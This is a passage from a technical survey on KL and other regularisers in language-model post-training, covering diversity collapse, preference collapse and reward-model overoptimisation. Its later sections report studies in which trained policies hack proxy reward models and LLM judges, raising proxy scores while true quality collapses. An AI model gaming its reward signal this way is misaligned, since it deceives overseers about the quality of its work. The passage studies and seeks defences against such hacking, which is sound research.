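These metrics can move in opposite directions. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared a base model with its fully trained reasoning version on story writing. EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model's wording was more varied, but its stories were more similar, so anyone reporting only EAD would have concluded that diversity had increased greatly.

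pass@k measures something else again. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts, the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. A fall in pass@k therefore shows that training has given up on some problems, but not whether the correct answers to the others have become more alike.

### How much the regularised optimum explains

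The case against the penalty rests on the ratio formula from *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When β is small, a slight difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. More training or better optimisation would not restore the lower-scoring response, because the optimum itself gives it almost no probability.

Two responses that differ in both reward and reference probability become equally likely at one value of the coefficient β. In an example from the same paper, one response earns 0.75 and another earns 1, and the first is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. They are equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. Raising β from there makes the first response more likely than the second, and lowering it does the reverse. Another pair would need a different value, so tuning β can't make many responses equally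 likely at once.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, but training can still reduce diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, across several coefficients and random seeds. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured, and the rest on 2. The optimum does not explain these results, because it would have kept the base model's ratio and so could not have produced a model that gives only 2.

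Training can narrow the output on the way to an optimum that would not. Suppose the reference policy fails 70% of the time, gives correct answer B 25% of the time and correct answer C 5%. With exact gradients and no penalty, the gradient for each correct answer's score is proportional to that answer's probability. B's score therefore rises five times as fast as C's at first, and the gap in speed widens as B becomes more likely relative to C. By the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%, the ratio of B to C has grown from 5:1 to about 60:1, although both earn the same reward. A KL penalty eventually pulls the ratio back to 5:1, but at β = 0.001 that takes hundreds of times as long as learning the task, and most runs stop when the reward levels off. Real training adds sampling noise, which could explain why some runs settled on 2.

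*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward rather than to the penalty. It argues that weak regularisation and too little exploration are incomplete explanations. Its remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by an estimate of how often the policy produces that outcome. In the tabular case, the gradient for an outcome's score is then the outcome's reward minus its probability times the sum of all rewards. This is zero when probabilities are proportional to rewards, so B and C would end up equally likely. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outcomes, arguing that KL and entropy terms do not directly control how often each outcome occurs.

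### Rescaling rewards to even out good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a threshold for a good response and an anchor z, the good response in the batch that the reference policy gives most often. Every good response y then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

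Substituting this into the reverse KL optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally likely. The change in reward can be very small. At β = 0.01, adding 0.016 to C's reward turns the 5:1 ratio into 1:1.

In the task where 1 and 2 were both correct, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often and were as accurate as ordinary training runs. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat, using rewards from a learned model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

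| Method | Score from a second reward model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct kinds of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not recover the lost embedding distance. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so the reverse KL version's gain over RLOO could easily be noise. The forward KL version's gain is about two standard errors. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the baseline, and the broader measures of molecular variety hardly changed.

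MARA's optimum gives equal probability to every response above the threshold, however strange the wording. Long responses can be correct but badly written in a huge number of ways, so the exact optimum has some of the same problems as an entropy bonus. A rare exploit that scores above the threshold also gets a large bonus for being rare, so MARA is safest where the checker is hard to fool. In the earlier four-response example, with the threshold at 1 and β = 0.305, MARA would raise the exploit's share from 7.5% to 32%.

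### When the loss is a minority view

Besides variety among correct answers, another concern is whether a model reflects disagreement among people. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the near-total loss of minority preferences. This collapse can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

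Suppose 60% of people prefer response X and 40% prefer Y. The standard model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, gives X a reward higher than Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The reverse KL optimum divides this gap by β before exponentiating it, so

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5^10, or about 58, so the 60:40 preference becomes 98:2. The table gives X's share for three reference policies. The last three rows show alternatives discussed below.

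| Objective | Reference gives X 50% | Reference gives X 10% | Reference gives X 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 98% | 86% | 99.8% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 60% | 14% | 93% |
| Entropy bonus only, τ = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Entropy 0.2, cross-entropy 0.1 | 88% | 72% | 96% |
| Entropy 1, cross-entropy 0.1 | 60% | 55% | 65% |

A small penalty coefficient exaggerates the majority, and a large one reproduces whatever imbalance the reference policy had. Xiao and colleagues focus on the second problem and show that switching to another f-divergence does not solve it, because the reference probability still multiplies the result. The calculation assumes rewards are on their original scale. If the code divides them by 2, the effective β doubles.

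To remove the bias, they look for a term R(π), added to each response's reward, that makes the optimum equal to e^r/Σe^r, which is 60:40 here. At any optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. At the desired policy, r equals ln π plus a constant, so the derivative of πR(π) has to equal −ln π plus a constant. Integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

The constants don't affect the optimum. What remains is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 and no reference policy.

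In practice, the entropy bonus ran into the problem described earlier. With the bonus, OPT-1.3B produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary KL-regularised training (lower values mean more predictable text). Xiao and colleagues therefore switched to a conditional version, which uses the entropy term where the reference probability is above a threshold and a KL term below it. This version brought the models' relative probabilities closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing the average KL divergence between the two from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

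That is better preference matching, but not clearly more diversity. In the OPT-1.3B run with the lowest divergence, entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.71. These values must be averages per token, and the responses had doubled in length, so the entropy of a whole response may have risen. The matching test also compares the probabilities of two exact strings. Under the reference models, one string was usually far more likely than the other, perhaps because they differed in length. Grouping responses by the view they express would be a better way to test whether a model represents a minority view.

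### Separate controls for diversity and the reference policy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give separate coefficients to the two parts of the KL penalty, α for the entropy bonus and β for the cross-entropy term, which favours responses that are likely under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

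Setting α = β gives the ordinary penalty. In general, the optimal distribution is the ordinary penalty's optimal distribution raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary sampling temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which makes odd tokens more likely, and these derail the rest of the response.

The split also helps with convergence proofs. The cross-entropy term is linear in π, so it adds no curvature. All the strong concavity in π comes from the entropy bonus, and raising α improves both the proof's constant and the diversity of the optimum. However, it also weakens the constraint that keeps responses fluent. With α ten times β, a response that is e^50 times less likely than another under the reference policy is only e^5 times less likely under the optimal policy if their rewards are equal.

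Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B models with a version of DPO that has the two coefficients, and found that intermediate settings worked best. Across nine combinations of quality and diversity measures, this version gave better trade-offs than DPO with ordinary temperature. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions without lowering accuracy.

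A model should not always reproduce a 60:40 split in raters' preferences. On a question of taste, the split may reflect a real difference between people, but on a factual question the 40% may be wrong. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, and that much of this was probably noise. When disagreement is noise, exaggerating the majority preference removes errors, as a majority vote would. Anyone who wants proportional answers therefore has to decide which prompts should get them.

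### Whether a larger coefficient preserves variety

The preference table shows that both sides can be right about reverse KL if they compare the trained model with different things. With an even reference policy, training with no penalty removes Y entirely, β = 0.1 keeps it at 2%, and β = 1 keeps it at 40%. The penalty therefore preserves diversity compared with an unpenalised run, but at β = 0.1 it leaves Y with only a twentieth of the share that matches people's preferences.

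When the rewards are equal, changing the coefficient affects training but not the optimum. A larger coefficient corrects drift in the ratio of B to C sooner, so it can still leave more variety after a run of realistic length.

The experimental support for raising the coefficient is weaker than this reasoning suggests. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts with PPO and a reverse KL coefficient of 0.05. The trained model's summaries of a given post varied much less than those of the supervised model it started from, as measured by EAD and embedding distance, though NLI diversity showed no clear difference. Raising the coefficient lowered performance, as expected, but also lowered the diversity of summaries for a given post.

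This can't continue indefinitely if training finds the optimum, because the regularised optimum approaches the supervised model as β grows, and the supervised model was the more diverse of the two. Either the study's coefficients were too small to reach the range where diversity rises, or the runs were far from their optima. The study is from 2023 and covers one kind of task, but it directly tested the advice to raise β and found that it didn't work.

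*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's outputs can lose much of their variety despite an ordinary KL penalty. All the paper's RLHF runs penalised distance from the supervised model, but on Reddit summaries the proportion of distinct token sequences still fell from 0.40 to 0.21 for Gemma-2B and from 0.36 to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. The paper then adds a bonus for unfamiliar text, based on how badly a small network predicts the model's next internal state. The bonus applies only when the model picks a token other than its most likely one.

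For Gemma-2B, the bonus recovered 37% of the lost variety in wording and 18% of the lost embedding distance, with a slightly higher reward. For Gemma-7B, it recovered only about 8% and 6%. Because the bonus changes what training rewards, these results are evidence for rewarding novelty directly, not for using a larger KL coefficient.

For reasoning tasks, *SAGE* (2026) describes a literature that mostly recommends removing or weakening the KL penalty. It reports that doing so can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable, encourages reward hacking or lowers pass@1. The gain in pass@k is compatible with the calculations above, because a strong penalty makes new solutions harder to find but helps keep old ones. It holds back a correct solution that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts, and it protects a solution given 5% of the time from disappearing during training.

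### Diversity lost before reinforcement learning

A KL penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference policy still has. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety remained after each training stage of Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate models. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks. The reinforcement learning stages had no KL term. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value.

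| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, which may explain why it lost so much diversity at the first stage. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model but trained on data from more sources, and it regained some of the lost diversity. If developers had used the supervised Think model as the reference policy for a KL penalty, preserving all of its diversity would have kept only 38% of the base model's. Turning off the model's reasoning at test time did not restore the lost diversity.

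RL-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and no matching run had a penalty, so the 93% diversity result can't be attributed to the missing KL term alone. The RL-Zero models also improved less, answering 50% to 61% of questions correctly on a school mathematics test, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that has changed less will tend to keep more of its original diversity. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning with no KL term removed 37% of the base model's diversity on the same test, so leaving out the penalty does not guarantee that diversity is preserved.

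The reward mattered too. RL-Zero models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while those trained on code kept 88%.

### Counting only correct answers

Some loss of diversity is desirable, because varied mistakes raise a model's diversity score and training that removes them lowers it. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. If diversity falls among all the responses but not among the correct ones, training has mostly removed errors.

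The share of the diversity loss that remained when the researchers counted only correct responses varied by task. It was 83% on an instruction-following test, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding test, and less than 10% on another. But embedding distance can miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers compared the programs' structure instead, Think's correct solutions were much more alike than those of the base and RL-Zero models.

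Variety among correct answers helps when a model can try more than once. On one coding test, Think beat Instruct on the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct led 98.2% to 95.7%. On an algebra test, a version of Think and a version of RL-Zero were each right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for Think.

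### Results with other divergences

Reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k. *The Choice of Divergence* (ICLR 2026) argues that researchers concentrated on reverse KL and largely overlooked other f-divergences as a remedy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. For learned rewards, Sun and colleagues describe less favourable earlier results, in which forward KL increased diversity but made the responses worse.

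In the closed forms, forward KL has a limited advantage over reverse KL. In the earlier example of whole solution strategies, based on *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a coefficient of 0.01 leaves all the strategies other than the best one at most 0.02% of the probability under reverse KL and at most 8% under forward KL. The forward KL limit shrinks in proportion to the coefficient, so the penalty's strength still needs to be checked after switching to forward KL.

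A flexible enough policy can match a target with several peaks under either reverse or forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the common description of reverse KL as seeking a single peak, and forward KL as covering all of them, comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated targets. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* emphasises the case where the policy cannot represent the target, and reverse KL favours the part the policy can produce most reliably. A language model is very flexible on any one prompt but shares its parameters across all of them, so neither case clearly applies and the effect on diversity has to be tested.

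Forward KL can also be used in two ways. The first is to keep the reward term and add a forward KL penalty for distance from the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this combined objective is not in general the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. The second is to choose a target, such as the reference policy restricted to correct responses, and minimise forward KL from that target directly. This loss becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response in the target, but estimating it normally requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) approximates it within each group of sampled responses. It gives higher-reward responses larger target shares, trains the policy's relative probabilities to match those shares, and adds this loss to GRPO's. The approximation can only preserve solutions that appear in the sample.

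### A test protocol

1. Measure the base model and the reference policy before training. Use the same prompts, temperature and number of samples for every model. Sixteen responses to each of 500 prompts is a reasonable start.
2. Report one measure of wording and one of meaning. For code, add a measure of program structure. For questions of opinion, group the responses by the view they express and compare the shares with survey data.
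3. Repeat the measurement with correct answers only. Use prompts on which every model has at least two correct answers, because otherwise the weaker model contributes only the easier prompts. For the Vendi score, also use the same number of correct answers from each model.
4. Include a few prompts with two equally good short answers, such as the choice between 1 and 2. With 400 samples, the margin of error on each answer's share is about five percentage points.
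5. Train with a coefficient of zero and at least four positive values, each about three times the last, with several random seeds. Compare runs that reach the same quality on a measure that training did not use, because equal coefficients do not make different penalties equally strong.
6. Estimate the regularised optimum by reweighting reference samples, as described earlier, and compare its diversity with that of the trained model.

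The comparison in the last step helps to identify the cause.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reference policy is already much narrower than the base model | Supervised fine-tuning or DPO | Broader training data or an earlier reference policy |
| The trained model and the estimated optimum are equally narrow | The objective | A separate entropy coefficient, or rescaled rewards |
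| The trained model is much narrower than the estimated optimum, and seeds favour different answers | The path of training | A larger coefficient, or larger groups of samples |
| Diversity falls among all answers but not among correct ones | Removal of errors | Usually nothing |

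## Testing the effect on reward hacking

Developers usually add a KL penalty to RLHF to limit reward hacking. The penalty could stop the policy before hacking becomes serious, or it could lead the policy to a higher true reward than an unpenalised run ever reaches. Only the second benefit requires a penalty, because developers can also get the first by saving checkpoints and picking the best one. An influential early experiment found the first benefit but no sign of the second.

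### A penalty that acted like early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured reward hacking without the expense of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters were trained on these labels, and PPO trained GPT-3 policies to maximise a proxy's score. The gold model also scored the policies' responses, which showed how much of the gain in proxy score was real.

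The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, the curve closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak is at ln d = a/b − 1, and the score is back where it started at ln d = a/b. Between those points d grows by a factor of e, so KL grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A run that goes that far past its best checkpoint has lost everything it gained.

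Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues also tested one at several strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score at a given distance from the starting policy did not depend on the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle sooner, which is why they compare it to early stopping. The proxy score at a given distance was higher with the penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. Larger proxy models and more comparison data did raise the gold score.

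They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also somewhat restrained the unpenalised runs. A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful, because the policy settles at a stable point and nobody has to stop the run at the right moment. But choosing the right coefficient requires the same independent measurements as choosing the right checkpoint.

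### Three newer tests

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) used a similar design with language models as judges. The gold judge, a large open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict its scores and then supplied the training reward. When these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked them. The smaller judges' scores rose towards 9 while the gold judge's scores collapsed.

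To see whether a KL penalty would prevent this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B against the largest such judge, which had 14 billion parameters. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all five runs ended in similar hacking.

The tested range of KL coefficients may have been too low. The experiment used GRPO, which divides scores by the group's standard deviation σ, so the effective coefficient in score points is βσ. If σ is half a point, the largest coefficient subtracts only 0.05 points per unit of KL. An exploit worth three extra points then offsets a KL divergence of 60, enough to make a response common even if its probability under the reference policy is e^(−60). The penalty also weakens as hacking spreads and the scores converge, because σ shrinks. And if the code put the k3 estimator in the loss, as GRPO code often does, the penalty was closer to forward KL, which restrains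 rare exploits least. The experiment is good evidence against relying on coefficients of this size with GRPO, but it doesn't show whether a much stronger penalty would work.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found that a KL penalty can make reward hacking worse. The experiment trained a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each. The checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer per problem. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the model's accepted answers to each problem were wrong.

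When each planted answer worked on only one problem, training without a penalty cut this share by about 10 percentage points. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the other 63, which reject that answer, lowered its probability everywhere. Giving each problem its own copy of the model removed this effect. A KL penalty also removed the benefit. The optimum under this penalty keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers, right or wrong. Raising β to 0.3 therefore brought the share back to 12.8%, while accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

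The 16-point fall has two causes. Even with a tiny β, the regularised optimum would have an accuracy of only 87.2%, because 12.8% of accepted answers would be wrong. This accounts for about 11 points. The other 5 come from ordinary regularisation bias, because β = 0.3 is strong enough that the optimum still includes some rejected answers.

The result reverses when the same wrong answer works on every problem. No problem then lowers that answer's probability, and at a learning rate of 0.003 the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points. A penalty that pulls the share back towards 12.8% would help in this case. Li and colleagues planted these errors and tested only one very small model, so it is unclear how often either case arises in language-model training.

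Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model instead. They accept that KL regularisation is pivotal with an ordinary reward model, though hacking still occurs. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model against an opponent that samples several responses and picks the highest-scoring one. The reward model learns to give that response a low score relative to the reference policy's responses while still predicting the human preferences in the dataset, so a response can keep a high score only if the data support it.

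On Reddit summaries, choosing the best of several samples with the new reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO trained with this reward model and no KL penalty also produced good summaries, even though it moved far from the dataset's distribution. Its results generally matched or beat those of DPO and two methods designed to resist reward hacking.

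| Study | Training reward | Measure of true quality | Effect of a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Learned reward model | Larger reward model | Same as stopping early |
| Liu and colleagues | Language-model judge | Larger judge | Similar hacking at every coefficient |
| Li and colleagues | Checker with planted errors | Correct answers | Restored the reference policy's share of hacks |
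| Xu and colleagues | Pessimistic reward model | Comparison with human summaries | Not needed |

These results are compatible. A penalty towards a reference policy reduces hacking when both the reference policy hacks less than the trained policy would without the penalty, and the coefficient is large enough to outweigh the exploit's extra reward. In the multiplication task without shared errors, the reference policy hacked more than the unpenalised model. In the judge experiment, the coefficient was probably too small. PET removes much of the exploit's extra reward, so a smaller coefficient can outweigh what remains.

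### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking even if the reference policy almost never hacks. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. Their results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and a light tail otherwise.

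Suppose the proxy reward of the reference policy's responses exceeds t with a probability of t^(−3), which is a heavy tail. Now raise the total probability of the responses above t to 10/t, and scale down the rest to make room. The responses above t score 1.5t on average, so the policy's average proxy reward rises by about 15, whatever t is. For large t, the reverse KL is about

$$\frac{10}{t}\left[\ln\frac{10/t}{t^{-3}} - 1\right].$$

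The logarithm grows more slowly than 10/t shrinks, so the KL goes to zero. The table compares this with a light tail, e^(−t), where the same change raises the average proxy reward by about 10.

| t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 15 points of proxy reward while 99.999% of its responses keep their original proportions. Its true utility hardly changes, and a KL limit would not prevent this. Replacing 10 with a larger number can make the gain arbitrarily large. For the same reason, the constant Z in the formula for the regularised optimum is infinite, so reward minus β times KL has no maximum at any β. A theorem that training converges to that optimum would not apply, because the optimum does not exist. Training might never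 find policies with such gains, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics.

A bounded reward rules out this failure, as does a light tail if the penalty is strong enough. If the errors are also independent of true utility, KL regularisation works very well. The regularised optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

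When V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The trained policy therefore has the same true utility as one trained with a perfect reward model, provided the average of e^(X/β) is finite. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is higher, because it also selects for error, but its true utility doesn't decrease as β falls.

The independence assumption usually fails. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, judge scores could not exceed 9, so their errors had no heavy tail, but the policies still hacked the reward. Gao and colleagues observed falling gold scores, which also rules out independent, normally distributed errors, because with such errors more proxy reward always means more true reward on average. Kwa and colleagues show that weaker assumptions are not enough. In one of their examples, the reward model is unbiased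 at every level of true utility but makes errors only on mediocre responses, with true utility between −1 and 1. Selecting for a very high proxy score then yields almost only mediocre responses, because large positive errors produce high scores more often than real quality does.

They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were close to a normal distribution. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would raise the average reward much at a low KL divergence. A policy that gave the best sequence in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The tests covered two fairly small reward models and measured the whole reward rather than its error, and the search may have missed some extreme scores. Still, the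 evidence suggests that hacking in RLHF is usually caused by dependent errors rather than heavy tails.

### Why chi-squared tracks uncertainty

A reward model learns from responses that the reference policy gives, so it is least reliable on responses that policy rarely gives. Let e(y) be its error on response y, and let ε be the root mean square error over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the error under another policy π is

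$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much less accurate the reward model can be for the new policy. KL gives no comparable limit. Suppose the reward model is correct except on one response, which it overrates by 1 and which the reference policy gives one time in a million. Then ε is 0.001. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 0.5, which equals the chi-squared bound, and its KL from the reference policy is 6.2. A policy restricted to a set of responses with a total reference probability of 0.2% has the same KL, but the bound on its average error is only 0.022.

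Because of this limit, a chi-squared penalty can bound how much the policy gains from errors, net of the penalty. The maximum gain grows like the square root of 1 + χ², while the penalty κχ² grows faster, so the gain minus the penalty never exceeds κ + ε²/(4κ), which is ε at κ = ε/2. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because the penalty lowers the objective when the policy relies on rewards that the data cannot confirm.

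Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces ln(π/π_ref) with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

and clips the resulting difference between the two responses, because the ratio can become very large. The new term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty. The logarithm keeps a KL penalty alongside it, so that no probability reaches exactly zero and the policy still determines a reward for every response.

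The theorem compares the trained policy with any policy π* that the data cover well enough. The number of human comparisons needed to come within a given distance of π*'s true reward is proportional to 1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref). This factor is 100 if π* always gives a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time. DPO's guarantee instead requires the data to cover every policy that training might choose, including those that exploit the reward model.

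χPO's guarantee has limits of its own. The number of comparisons also contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the range of the true reward. At R = 5 that is 485 million, so the bound is no guide to how much data to collect. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the regularised optimum. If preferences can be cyclic, as in the games discussed earlier, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed on the strength of data that cover only one good policy.

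An example in the χPO paper shows how its combined penalty differs from reverse KL. The reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers 0.5% of the time, one worth 1 and the other 0, and its remaining answers are also worth 0. If the dataset contains neither unusual answer, the reward model may confuse them and give the worthless one a score of 1. Always giving the decent answer would earn 0.5. With the best coefficient for each method, the policy earns about 0.42 under reverse KL and 0.48 under the combined penalty. Reverse KL is also more sensitive to the coefficient. Its best β is about 0.22, and at 0.11 the policy gives that worthless answer half the time. In a more elaborate example in the paper, DPO fails at every coefficient.

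In the experiments, Pythia-1B was trained on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
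| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At their best settings, χPO and DPO perform indistinguishably. χPO tolerates a badly chosen coefficient or too much training, while DPO collapses. This is partly because, at the same β, χPO applies a chi-squared penalty as well as a KL penalty, so it restrains the policy more. The experiment therefore supports using the chi-squared penalty to guard against poor tuning, but not to produce better summaries than a well-tuned KL penalty does.

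### Why a supervised loss can act as an adversary

PET builds its pessimism by training the reward model against an opponent. A 2024 method called RPO, which both Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues discuss, gets a similar effect by adding a supervised loss to DPO. The link between the two takes a few lines of algebra. Let L(r) be the loss of a reward model r on the preference data. The policy tries to do well under the least favourable reward model that still fits the data:

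$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ L(r) + \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big) \Big\}.$$

The coefficient η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's score compared with fitting the data.

1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds.
2. The policy's best response is the regularised optimum for r, which can be written π_r. It makes the average reward minus the KL penalty equal to β ln Z.
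3. The formula for π_r also gives r = β ln(π_r/π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging this over the reference policy's responses and subtracting it from β ln Z leaves β·KL(π_ref‖π_r).
4. Writing r in terms of π_r turns L(r) into the DPO loss.

What remains is to minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

The second term is forward KL, which amounts to supervised training on the reference policy's responses. The supervised loss already includes the effect of an adversary, so there is no need to train one.

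This is the same penalty that Wu and colleagues added to SAIL to give it curvature. But the derivation doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes a fixed dataset and SAIL collects preferences on fresh responses. Huang and colleagues point out that a method with guarantees for fresh data uses the opposite sign. It rewards the policy for moving away from familiar responses, so that new comparisons can show which unfamiliar ones are good. The penalty may therefore slow the correction of errors when new data are being collected, even though it protects against those errors when the dataset is fixed.

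The weak step is the swap in step 1, which is valid if the set of possible reward models is convex, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set. In the example with two unusual answers, suppose the only candidates are the correct reward model and the one that confuses the two answers. Both fit the data equally well and have the same supervised loss, so the loss does not favor the correct one. If their average were available, it would score both unusual answers at 0.5, the same as the decent answer. It would also have a lower supervised loss than either candidate, so the exploit would lose its advantage. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the supervised loss does not give the guarantee that χPO has, and they consider convexity unrealistic for language models.

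### Penalising steep rewards

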